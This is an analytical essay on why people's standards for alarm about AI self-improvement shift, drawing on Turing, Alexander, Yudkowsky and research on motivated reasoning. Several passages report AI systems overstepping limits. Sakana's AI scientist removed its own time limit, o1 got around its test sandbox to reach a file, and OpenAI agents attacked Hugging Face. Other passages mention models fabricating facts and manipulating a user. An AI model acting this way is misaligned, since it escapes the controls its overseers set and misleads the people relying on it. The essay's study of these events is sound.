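| Hinton and Bengio | March 2024: no AI able to improve itself without human approval and assistance | 28 September 2026: governments should prepare before an explosion begins (GovAI, InfoCom) | Trigger | Kept; alarm came before a declared crossing |
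| Kokotajlo | 2025: "superhuman coder"; later, tasks of three years | April 2026: "automated coder", tasks of one year | Precursor, in a forecast | Lowered |
| 25 interviewees | August and September 2025: coding the most frequent milestone (Field and colleagues) | No second interview | Precursor, in some cases close to a sign | Unknown |
| Amodei | January 2026: no "extreme actions" without evidence (Amodei) | September 2026: self-improvement "starting to happen", so slow down (Amodei); November: prevent the "full" version (Amodei) | None of the three | Never stated in advance; alarm before full automation |
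| Pachocki | 6 September 2026: slow down voluntarily, as self-improvement may come (Mint, Exame) | 22 November 2026: limits "regardless of the degree of automation" (OpenAI) | Precursor | Lowered |
| Ruthenis | GPT-3 years: afraid of GPT-4, by his own recollection | Late 2026: a loop built from present methods is probably not the endgame | Sign, loosely | Raised, with reasons; the earlier half rests on memory |

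## Why a capability seems ordinary once it exists

Ruthenis became less afraid of AI after thinking about how present systems work. A capability can come to seem less significant this way without anybody wanting it to, and the same process might explain both the AI effect and a higher bar for alarm. People first imagine a feat as a whole and think only a mind could do it. Then engineers build a machine that does it, using parts that all look mechanical. Observers inspect the parts, find no mind in any of them, and decide that the feat never needed one. People who never inspect the parts can reach the same conclusion just by using the machine every day.

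### Turing and Brooks

Turing described this process in a BBC radio discussion called "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue entry for the typescript, *AMT/B/6*, lists the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January.

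Braithwaite doubted that a machine could notice a vague analogy. Turing answered with the example of a man who can't follow an explanation of the double negative until someone tells him it's like crossing the road and then crossing back. Turing guessed that the brain saves parts by using the same ones for both ideas, so the remark about the road gives another way to reach the parts that handle the double negative. If so, a computer could do the same. He predicted that if he explained this at greater length, his listeners would feel uneasy, admit that a machine could do all that, and add, "but I wouldn't call it thinking". Once people see cause and effect at work in the brain, he said, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

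If people stop calling a mental process thinking once they can explain it, Turing said, one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". He was describing where other people's attitude leads, not giving his own definition. He was also talking about brains. If explaining a process is enough to show that it isn't thinking, then a sufficiently good neuroscience would show that people don't think either, which would be a strange conclusion.

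Newman had a good reply to the listeners Turing imagined. He agreed that people are disappointed to learn that a computer only adds, multiplies and uses the results to decide what to add and multiply next. But he compared them to someone who looks at the mosaics in the churches of Ravenna through binoculars and says they aren't really pictures, just little coloured stones with cement in between. Learning how a picture was made doesn't show that it isn't a picture.

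Some explanations give more reason to doubt a capability than Newman's stones do. ELIZA matched a user's words to scripted replies, and its script shows that it did not understand the user's troubles. One way to tell the cases apart is to test whether the same parts also produce related abilities. If they do, the explanation shows how the machine does the task, but if they fail when the task changes slightly, it shows that the machine was doing something else.

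Turing wrote in a 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. Gonçalves (2025) connects this passage with the AI effect in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, and argues that Turing chose average people as interrogators partly because he expected experts to explain away the possibility of intelligence in machines.

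The expert in Turing's example may not be the one making the mistake. The other man may be impressed only because he doesn't know the rules. *(Un)making AI Magic* (2024), which draws on the anthropologist Alfred Gell, traces people's enchantment with new technology to the uncertainty that comes from only partly understanding it. If that is right, some of the original awe came from ignorance, and losing that awe may just be a correction.

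Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the best-known modern version of Turing's remark to *Wired* in 2002. "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical", he said, as quoted in *Prospect*, and then we call it "just a computation", which writers often shorten to "just computation". His "we" seems to include the researchers who did the figuring out. The *Prospect* columnist, who used the phrase "boring old computing", gave the example of handwriting recognition, which people decided had never been AI once it worked well enough to sell.

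Language models are a difficult case for this account, because nobody has figured them out in the way Brooks meant. Jefferson took Turing to be talking about the unknown wiring of the human brain, and Turing corrected him, pointing out that engineers knew the wiring of their computer and it still did unexpected things. Similarly, language model developers know what arithmetic a model performs but usually can't say why it gave one answer rather than another. Turing's "mental processes that we don't understand" would therefore include much of what these models do, yet people explain them away as readily as they did chess programs.

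A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, wrote that language models aren't really black boxes, that they are "piles of statistical inferences", and that they will obviously never be intelligent. Another commenter pointed out that engineers can't reason rigorously about which inputs will lead to which outputs, as they can when designing aircraft control systems. The first commenter's description of the parts was true and made the models seem less mysterious, but it gave little help in predicting what a model would do next. So a capability can seem ordinary when people merely feel that they understand it, which is much easier than actually understanding it.

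### Alexander's danger signs

Alexander's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2024) applies the argument to danger. It begins with the AI effect, and one of its examples is consciousness. When Alexander studied philosophy around 2004, many philosophers thought that if a computer said it was conscious, and nobody had deliberately programmed it to, it probably was. Language models now say this constantly unless companies train them not to, and people laugh it off as imitation. They have a good case. The philosophers' criterion was reasonable for a machine that had not learned from human writing, but a model trained on a huge amount of it would probably claim to be conscious whether or not it was.

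Alexander offers three explanations of the AI effect and accepts all of them. Imitating intelligence without having it may be unexpectedly easy. Human egos may be so fragile that people will always refuse to credit a machine with intelligence. Or "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept, because it always consists of steps that don't seem intelligent, and minds differ only in whether people have grasped their tricks. He thinks a single advance tends to look like a mere trick, while dismissing many advances together looks more like "culpable moving of goalposts". On reflection he favours the third explanation, which is close to Turing's.

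He then asks what would make an AI dangerous. In 2010, he writes, this was an easy question. A dangerous AI would lie to its users to achieve its goals and do things its creators had never programmed and didn't want. It would "edit its own code to gain more power", or break out of the computer on which its developers were testing it. He claims that AI has now done all of this and that nobody minds. Language models make up facts, which he regards as lying to get a good rating from people. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage, and people found this funny.

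For the last two signs, Alexander discusses two incidents from 2024. Sakana, a Japanese startup, had built an "AI scientist" that proposed hypotheses about computer programs, tested them and wrote papers on the results. When it couldn't finish in the time its developers allowed, it edited its own code to remove the limit. Alexander relied on Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the incident and was unimpressed, because the system's coding tool was built to fix errors and treated running out of time as one. The other incident occurred during a test of the hacking ability of OpenAI's o1 model, nicknamed Strawberry. The testers had mistakenly put the target file out of reach, and o1 got around the restrictions of the test environment to obtain it. OpenAI called this benign, but added that it showed key elements of "power seeking", meaning that the model gathered extra resources when its goal proved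 impossible. Alexander's summary was that the testers had told a hacking AI to get a file by hacking.

Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape from their computers, develop creepy goals and hide all this from their programmers, and everyone treats it as one more problem for the cybersecurity staff. Bad behaviour by AI would seem as ordinary as Excel turning things into dates. He introduces this conclusion with a Twitter exchange between Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Yudkowsky, and says the essay is his attempt to explain why this would happen. He thinks that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", which is a stronger claim than that people will ignore scary behaviour. He says he can't call this attitude wrong, because it would have been silly to panic about ELIZA or about invented references, but that it makes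 red lines very hard to draw.

Like Tegmark on teaching AI to code, Alexander names nobody who held the views on his 2010 list, so the list can't show that anyone dropped them. The incidents also match the list only loosely. The list describes an AI that edits its code *to gain more power*, while Sakana's system edited code to get a little more running time for a task its developers had given it. Someone who was afraid of the first in 2010 could read about the second and stay calm without changing their bar for alarm.

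Alexander's strongest claim has also held up badly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down the development of AI. A real AI had done roughly what Alexander imagined people shrugging off, and it seemed scary to the head of a company that builds such systems. Perhaps some others did shrug, but a person can be unmoved by an incident and still be worried, because someone who already expected AI systems to start breaking into companies would learn little when they did.

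### Yudkowsky's smoke

Yudkowsky made a similar prediction seven years before Alexander, in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017). He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky concludes that people look to others to learn whether it is acceptable to be afraid. A fire alarm is useful because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so no one looks foolish for leaving.

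Yudkowsky expects many signs of artificial general intelligence before it arrives but no alarm, because each sign will be open to argument. He also criticizes the signs that leading machine-learning scientists were waiting for. In his account, some would believe that general AI was near only once an AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical. But as Brooks observed, abilities stop feeling magical to engineers who know how to build them, so Yudkowsky thinks these experts would be late, in effect waiting until general AI exists.

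Still, Alexander and Yudkowsky predict different things about private opinion. If Alexander is right, people who see an AI misbehave don't feel afraid. If the smoke experiment is the better model, many of them are afraid but are waiting for somebody else to act first, so people should express more fear in anonymous interviews than in public statements. Field and colleagues did find a great deal of worry in their anonymous interviews, and the open statement by employees of AI companies looks like worried people acting together. Neither fact is decisive, since worried people are more likely to accept an interview or sign a statement, but both fit the smoke experiment better than they fit Alexander's explanation.

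Yudkowsky's essay also contains the best defence of the AI effect. He points out that the first impressive feats a machine performs are unlikely to be a fair sample. They tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, because those are the easiest to achieve by some shortcut. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought.

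Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose an observer gives a new machine a 5% chance of being generally intelligent, in which case it can certainly perform some feat. The observer also thinks there is a 30% chance that the feat has a shortcut, and a 50% chance that the engineers have found the shortcut if there is one. A machine without general intelligence then performs the feat with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the machine succeeds, the chance that it is generally intelligent rises to

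0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 26%,

and the chance that the feat has a shortcut rises from 30% to about 82%. If the engineers then open the machine and show the observer the shortcut, the 26% falls to roughly zero. This observer was excited by the feat, looked inside, and ended up thinking less of the feat and no better of the machine. From outside this is the AI effect, though every step was correct reasoning.

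With the same numbers, if one machine performs three feats that would each need their own shortcut, the chance of it doing them all without general intelligence is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The observer should then be 94% confident that the machine is generally intelligent. This may be why Alexander found single advances trivial and the whole series impressive. A critic can reply that the shortcuts aren't independent. That is a reasonable objection for language models, because learning from a vast amount of human writing might be one shortcut that works for poetry, pronouns and exam questions. But a shortcut that works for almost everything is hard to distinguish from general ability, so the objection weakens as the machine does more.

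### Blue dots

A capability might also come to seem ordinary just because people see it often, whether or not they think they understand it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For others, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, this second group's idea of blue widened, and they started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

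Participants' idea of blue widened as blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers warned some of them that this would happen, and even when they instructed people to be consistent and paid them for it. The researchers found the same pattern when participants judged which computer-generated faces looked threatening and which research proposals were unethical. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

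This might apply to AI. If reports of AI systems that deceive or disobey people become common, a borderline case that would have counted as alarming in 2015 may no longer count in 2026, even if nobody decided to change the standard or had a motive to. A sincere wish to be consistent may not prevent the shift, since neither warnings nor money helped in the experiment. The AI effect could work the same way, with people's idea of intelligence narrowing as machines perform more intelligent acts.

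The experiment has limits as a model. Participants' judgements changed mostly for the ambiguous dots, and they still recognised very blue ones. By analogy, frequency might change how researchers judge an incident like o1's without changing how they would judge an AI that was openly seizing power. Participants also judged the dots in a single session, while researchers can check their judgements for consistency by comparing notes with colleagues and rereading what they wrote ten years ago. Frequency also doesn't explain the response to Deep Blue, because critics dismissed it as soon as it won, when it had hardly had time to become commonplace.

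If seeing more incidents narrows people's idea of what is alarming, that idea should have narrowed most among the staff of AI companies, who see more AI misbehaviour than anyone else. That prediction seems to be wrong, because they were among the loudest voices of concern in 2026. They might have been louder still if they had seen fewer incidents, but in that case something else has outweighed the effect. A proper test would show people the same incident after they had read about many others or only a few.

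### When an explanation should reassure people

Explaining how a machine does something removes the feat's significance only if that significance depended on an assumption about what was happening inside the machine. Hofstadter inferred that playing chess well required general intelligence, and the inference failed when search turned out to be another way to win. Most claims that a machine is intelligent depend on a similar assumption, because "intelligent" describes what produces a performance as much as the performance itself.

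Some alarms have this form too. A person who reads that an AI removed its own time limit may infer that it wanted freedom and will want more of it later. Koppel's explanation undermines that inference, because a tool that fixes errors has no particular interest in freedom. Alexander is right to be calm about this incident, and his calm isn't evidence that he has raised his bar for alarm.

Other alarms depend on what the machine does. If an AI system can break into a hospital's computers, it doesn't matter to the patients whether it got in by thinking, searching or matching patterns. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that even a toaster would be dangerous if somebody gave it the nuclear launch codes. A further commenter objected that people who argue that current systems aren't intelligent tend to slip in "and therefore they're not a threat", which doesn't follow.

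The dull explanation for o1 getting round its restrictions is that it was pursuing an ordinary task and the way was open. This makes the incident seem trivial, but it is, if anything, more worrying than a rare malicious streak, which developers could hope to find and remove. Any capable system might do the same when its task is hard and its restrictions are badly set up, and people often set up computers badly, so there could be many more such incidents.

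A machine's inner workings sometimes matter even to an alarm based on effects. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that cars and guns are dangerous too, but that you can avoid an unattended one by not standing in front of it. A machine that pursues goals across changing circumstances is harder to avoid. Whether a system does this is partly a question about its inner workings, but people can also investigate it from outside by blocking the system's path and watching whether it looks for another.

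The worry about self-improvement is mostly about its effects. AI could begin improving itself too fast for people to correct mistakes, whether it writes code by insight or by statistics. A concerned researcher would therefore be wrong to stop worrying about AI coding because "it's only pattern matching", but could reasonably stop if the code turned out to save AI companies little time.

Ruthenis's argument is partly about how the loop works internally, but he uses it to predict that the loop would stall at whatever a computer can't check. An explanation can legitimately reassure someone this way, because the prediction could turn out to be wrong. If the loop began to produce new concepts, he would have to worry again, even if everything he had written about its parts were true.

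## What people protect when they change a criterion

Ruthenis dropped a criterion for alarm because an explanation changed what he expected AI to do. People can also drop a criterion because they dislike the conclusion it led them to. They can usually still accept that the machine won the game or wrote the program, and change their minds only about what that proves.

Suppose a composer believes that machines can't be creative, and has said for years that a good melody from a computer would prove him wrong. Then a computer writes one. He could give up his belief, but "creative" is a vague word, and he can think of other things it might require, such as an intention to express something or a break with earlier styles. Philosophers defended some of these criteria long before computers existed. He decides that the true mark of creativity is intention, which he is sure the program lacks. He has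 said nothing false, and his new criterion may even be better than his old one, but he wouldn't have looked for it if the melody had been bad.

The more defensible criteria there are, the more likely the composer is to get the verdict he wants by choosing one after he hears the melody. Suppose there are four, each with a 40% chance of giving him that verdict. His chance is 40% if he picks one beforehand, but if he picks afterwards, he gets the verdict whenever at least one of the four gives it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, if the criteria are independent.

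### Why people need a reason

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe something merely because they want to. They try to be rational, and look for a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". If they can't find one, they give up the conclusion they wanted. But the wish affects their search, because they look through their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion, sometimes combine them into new theories, and don't notice that they have used only part of what they know. With a different wish, they might have justified the opposite conclusion and felt just as objective.

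Kunda reviewed a set of experiments in which psychologists led some students to think that extraverts do better academically and others to think that introverts do. Most of the students were extraverts. Those who learned that introversion was useful rated themselves as less extraverted than the others did, but still considered themselves extraverts. In a related study, students led to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions on which they had been introverted, and recalled them sooner.

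David Dunning and colleagues studied why so many people think they are above average. Everybody can be above average in sensitivity if each person defines it by the things they do well. Dunning found that people overrate themselves more on vague traits than on clear ones, and that they overrate themselves less when they have to use a specific definition. "Intelligent" and "dangerous" are both vague, while a score on the Winograd puzzles is not. Abraham Tesser found that people who lose to someone similar to them tend to decide that the activity isn't very important to them, which looks even more like the AI effect. It isn't obvious, though, that people see a computer as similar enough to them for losing to it to hurt.

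Kunda's account also limits how far a wish can shift a belief. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith got participants to tell somebody that a boring task had been a lot of fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, people initially rated the task about −0.45, and those who had praised it later rated it 1.35. Their opinions moved towards what they had said, but not nearly as far. Similarly, a wish might move a researcher from one defensible alarm bar to another, say from AI that does half the research to AI that does all of it. It probably couldn't convince someone that self-improving AI was harmless after they had worried about it for twenty years.

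Wishes can also affect memory. Psychologists persuaded some participants that brushing their teeth was unhealthy, and those participants reported having brushed less often recently than participants who had heard that it was healthy. A concerned researcher who says he never thought of AI coding as the danger point could therefore be sincere and wrong. So could someone who, like Tegmark, remembers that everybody used to think of it that way.

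### Choosing the standard after seeing the result

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether people change a criterion to get the result they prefer. In their 2005 paper *Constructed Criteria*, participants assessed applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but not streetwise. Participants gave more weight to whichever quality the male applicant had, though they didn't rate him as more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same file. For a professorship in women's studies, the bias favoured women. The bias disappeared when participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

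That result is weak evidence on its own. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, consider other explanations for how people judge such applicants. Participants may just expect men to make better police chiefs, may want to favour women for political reasons, or may have guessed what the study is about. Critics had raised this kind of objection in Kunda's field since the 1970s, pointing out that a self-serving conclusion may be the one that seems most likely given what a person already believes.

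Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross addressed the objection in 2011 by recruiting people whose hopes conflicted with their beliefs: future parents who thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care. These participants read about studies that reached different results using different methods, either random assignment or statistical matching of similar children. They judged whichever method had found day care harmless to be the better one. Prior belief can't explain this, since they had believed day care was worse. Tierney and colleagues warn that the design depends on measuring people's beliefs and desires accurately, which is difficult.

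Charles Ebersole later repeated the day-care study with more people. He asked some of them which method they considered more valid before they learned each method's results. He preregistered predictions about how this commitment would affect the influence of prior beliefs, and a reanalysis by Tierney and colleagues supported those predictions.

People can also keep the same criterion but change how much evidence they require before accepting that something has met it. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had participants test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a strip that was really ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to test the strip again. They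 also thought of more unusual things in their lives that might have spoiled the test, and rated it as less accurate.

In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information they uncovered piece by piece. Those who liked the student kept looking, but those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert writes in a passage quoted by Decision Science News.

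Different standards of evidence can produce large disagreements even when nobody believes anything false. Suppose two scientists start out undecided about whether AI coding is greatly speeding up AI research, and each good study that supports this doubles the odds that it's true. A scientist who needs to be 80% sure will be convinced after two studies, because the odds are then 4 to 1. One who needs to be 95% sure will want five, because four studies only bring the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Both can truthfully say they are following the evidence. If the demanding scientist would have accepted the opposite conclusion after two studies, he is biased, but checking his reasons for doubting any particular study won't reveal it.

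### Being human when machines are clever

*Social identity theory* holds that people define the groups they belong to partly by contrast with other groups. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford applied this idea to AI in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. When the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, they had noticed that people discussing it seemed defensive and tended to bring up what AI still couldn't do. They wondered whether people were starting to define humanity by contrast with AI.

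*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. They expected people to see ten as *shared* with AI, including using logic, using language, doing computations and recognising faces, and ten as *distinctive* of humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. As expected, the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. But respondents rated humans as more capable of all twenty, even computation, at which pocket calculators outperform people.

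In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. They did not rate the shared ones lower, though Santoro and Monin had predicted that they would. "They didn't say logic is less central to human nature", Santoro told Simmons.

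Santoro and Monin used the remaining studies to look for other causes. One checked whether the effect came from thinking of a non-human thing in human terms. Another examined whether it was due solely to *demand*, meaning that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In the last, simply mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect without any article. Together, these studies make it unlikely that the result came from something peculiar to the two articles. They don't show that participants felt threatened, since a contrast can draw attention to a difference without upsetting anyone. For example, someone who has just read about bats might rate feathers as more essential to birds.

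The effect Santoro and Monin found may be small. An experiment with about 400 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation, so their result doesn't mean that a news article changes anyone's view of human nature very much.

The study measures what people think is essential to being human, not whether they think a given machine is intelligent. Someone could be deeply impressed by a chatbot's reasoning and still decide that love matters more than he had realised. A fall in the ratings for logic or language would have been the closest thing in the data to the AI effect in Tesler's sense, but those ratings didn't fall. Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, accurately says that participants boosted the *relative* importance of the distinctive traits. So there is decent evidence that news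 about AI leads people to emphasise what machines lack, which fits Tesler's explanation of the AI effect but doesn't show the effect itself.

Santoro and Monin gathered their data shortly before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who now use these models every day have stopped feeling threatened, or will keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves. Chatbots now imitate some of the ten distinctive attributes fairly well, such as humour and having a personality.

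In a later study, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 entities, including AI systems. On average, they placed the agency of AI systems, meaning abilities such as planning and acting, somewhere between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The study collected ratings at only one point in time, so it can't show that anyone lowered their opinion of AI after it improved. But the ratings do suggest that people can deny a machine a mind and still hold it responsible for what it does.

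Other experiments found the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted to be unique. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, machines that displayed social and emotional abilities led people to see them as having humanlike minds, and then to judge actual people as less human. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, participants who had seen robots do things like dancing were more willing to support giving workers shakes instead of meals or housing them in capsule dormitories. When the robots had extreme abilities unlike any person's, participants saw people as more human.

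If people were protecting human uniqueness, emotional robots ought to provoke the strongest defence, because Santoro and Monin's participants relied on emotion to set humans apart. Instead, people seem to have accepted the robots as more humanlike and lowered their view of people in general. The studies measured different things, so this isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that the motive to protect human uniqueness depends on the machine's abilities seeming foreign, and that it may weaken as dealing with AI becomes more like dealing with a person.

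### Experts whose forecasts failed

Most of these participants had probably not thought hard about the question before the experiment. Concerned researchers have spent years on theirs and published their opinions, so the closest comparison is with other experts who made public forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He went back to many of the experts after events had shown who was right, and found that those who had been wrong usually kept most of their confidence in the theory behind their forecast.

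Some experts who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that they were right about the direction but wrong about the date, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Any of these defences can be true, and Tetlock didn't think they were all excuses, but he was suspicious because experts used them so unevenly. Those whose forecasts had come true hardly ever said that they had almost been wrong. He also asked experts to state in advance how far they would change their minds if events went against them, and when that happened, they tended to change their minds less than they had said they would. The gap was largest among people who explained everything by one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin.

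Tetlock's study of experts suggests that people may raise their bar for alarm to protect a theory, a motive that is not usually suspected. Suppose a researcher forecast that AI coding would set off a runaway loop, and then saw AI write most of a company's code without one. If he raises his bar to full automation, he can keep his theory and go on warning people, as alarmed as before. He may be right that only his timing was off, since nobody has yet seen what full automation does.

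In other experiments by Tetlock, which Kunda cites, participants judged a simulated murder trial. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict relied less on the evidence they saw first. Telling participants after they had seen the evidence, but before they reached a verdict, made no difference. Asking concerned researchers now to justify their calm about AI coding may therefore improve their explanations without improving the judgement behind them.

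### What concerned researchers have to protect

The simplest motive is hope, since anyone who thinks that AI may kill everyone they love has a reason to want the dangerous point to be further away. Kunda describes a 1960 experiment in which William McGuire persuaded people that certain events were more likely than they had thought, and they came to see those events as more desirable. Kunda takes this to mean that people want to think the future will be pleasant. In the same way, a researcher who has concluded that nobody will stop AI from improving itself might come to find the early stages less frightening. This is conjecture as an explanation of what concerned researchers think, and the public record includes people who did the opposite, such as Kokotajlo, who moved his milestone closer.

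A more specific motive is to protect one's credibility, which suffers when an alarm seems premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers ridiculed the decision. OpenAI released the whole model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who have lived through such an episode have a reason to wait longer the next time, though they may also have learned something true about how quickly harm follows from a new ability. Amodei's complaint about the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 shows that concerned researchers hold early alarms against one another. Tetlock's work is good evidence that experts protect a reputation for having been right, but he studied political experts, and applying his finding to AI researchers relies on cases like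 these.

Critics of AI companies most often mention jobs and equity. An engineer whose shares would lose value if her company stopped training models has a financial interest in thinking that it needn't stop yet. There is some experimental evidence that such interests affect judgment. Kunda reports that Steven Neuberg and Susan Fiske found people liked a stranger better when their own reward depended on the stranger's performance. But a real stake also gives a person a reason to be right. Tierney and colleagues set out both predictions for parents who use day care. These parents should reason worse about it than people who only plan to use it if they need to justify their choice, but better if higher stakes make people more careful.

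Some people have acted against this motive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it would not take former employees' shares away. Few others refused as he did, so his sacrifice doesn't show that the motive is weak in his former colleagues, and may even suggest that it is strong.

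A difference between company staff and outsiders wouldn't prove much either. People who think the danger is distant are more willing to take a job at an AI company, and people who come to think it is close are more likely to leave. So the staff could be calmer on average even if none of them had ever bent a criterion.

Staff at AI companies may also have less need to bend a criterion than critics suppose. Kunda reports that people change their attitudes to justify their actions mainly when they freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because that threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Building a technology that one thinks may be catastrophic seems to qualify. But Claude Steele and Thomas Liu found that the attitude change disappears when people have another way to think well of themselves. Concerned researchers at AI companies have such a way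 in the argument that careful people should be at the front because otherwise careless people will be. Those who believe this can admit that self-improvement is an urgent danger and keep working at these companies.

Jobs and equity may influence what employees think should be done about the danger more than whether they admit it. Employees influenced this way would be frank about the danger but favour remedies that let the company carry on, such as short delays or rules that bind its competitors equally. Much of what company leaders said in 2026 fits this pattern. But it also fits the view that one company stopping by itself would achieve nothing, which many people without shares hold too, so it isn't strong evidence of bias.

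Other motives favour keeping the bar low. Organisations that work on AI risk depend largely on donors who are worried about it, and a writer known for warning of catastrophe would lose readers and standing by saying the danger had lessened. Ruthenis hesitated before publishing his more reassuring view. Companies can also gain from alarm, because warnings that a product might take over the world make it sound powerful. The only systematic evidence is indirect. Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others, which suggests that the media reward confident and dramatic claims. How much these motives have shaped the opinions of concerned researchers is a guess.

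Status and funding could also give organisations that warn about AI a reason to favour a low bar before AI reaches it and a higher one afterwards. If AI crossed the bar and no catastrophe followed, an organisation that had warned about AI coding and had nothing further to warn about would look mistaken, while one that had moved on to warning about full automation would still have a cause.

Researchers have so many possible motives that a critic can explain almost any opinion, for example by saying that a researcher who raises her bar is protecting her shares, or that one who keeps it where it was is protecting her grant. The psychological evidence makes it plausible that some concerned researchers have shifted a criterion to suit themselves, because they have the same biases as other people and the criteria are vague. But it can't be used to estimate how many have done so or to identify them.

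### Human uniqueness and professional pride

The motive Tesler proposed, the wish to keep intelligence for humans, probably doesn't explain why concerned researchers raised their bar for alarm. They worry because, like Good, they think machines could match any human ability. People who find that idea unbearable are unlikely to become concerned researchers, and any who did would have given up the wish long before AI wrote code.

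The attributes that Santoro and Monin's participants retreated to are also irrelevant to self-improvement, because a system doesn't need a sense of humour or a capacity for love to design a better system. Someone who came to see those attributes as the essence of humanity would have no reason to think that self-improvement was further off.

A narrower version of the motive might apply to concerned researchers, many of whom do AI research themselves and may be attached to the idea that their own work is unusually hard to automate. When AI learns to program, a researcher who used to spend most of the day programming can decide that choosing problems and judging results was always the real work, much as Dunning's participants defined sensitivity by their own strengths. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do various jobs better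 and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast was around 2053 for surgeons and decades later for AI researchers.

The AI researchers who expected their own work to be among the last automated could have been right, even if their answer looks like vanity, since a machine that can do AI research might soon learn to do most other work. They answered before AI could write useful programs, so they can't have been reacting to its success at programming. Most were not strongly concerned about AI self-improvement. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who are more concerned, expected AI to master research judgement soon after coding.

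If professional pride shapes researchers' criteria, we would expect them to count as "real research" whatever parts of the job AI can't yet do, and to count fewer parts as AI improves. Unlike the wish for human uniqueness, pride could lead even people who fully expect machines to overtake them to raise their bar for alarm. So far this is a conjecture supported by one suggestive survey.

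## Whether AI coding was a good sign of self-improvement

A researcher could move her bar for alarm from AI coding to full automation because of evidence rather than wounded pride. When AI wrote most of a company's code and runaway progress didn't follow, she may have learned that coding was a poor proxy for what she feared. That would be an honest revision if AI really was writing most of the code and progress really hadn't accelerated. In the summer of 2026 there was decent evidence for both, but by November it was much harder to maintain that nothing had accelerated.

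### How much of the work AI was doing

Almost all the figures on AI coding inside AI companies come from the companies themselves. The best-known ones are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Greg Brockman had claimed in April that OpenAI's models wrote a share of that company's code similar to Claude's at Anthropic, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

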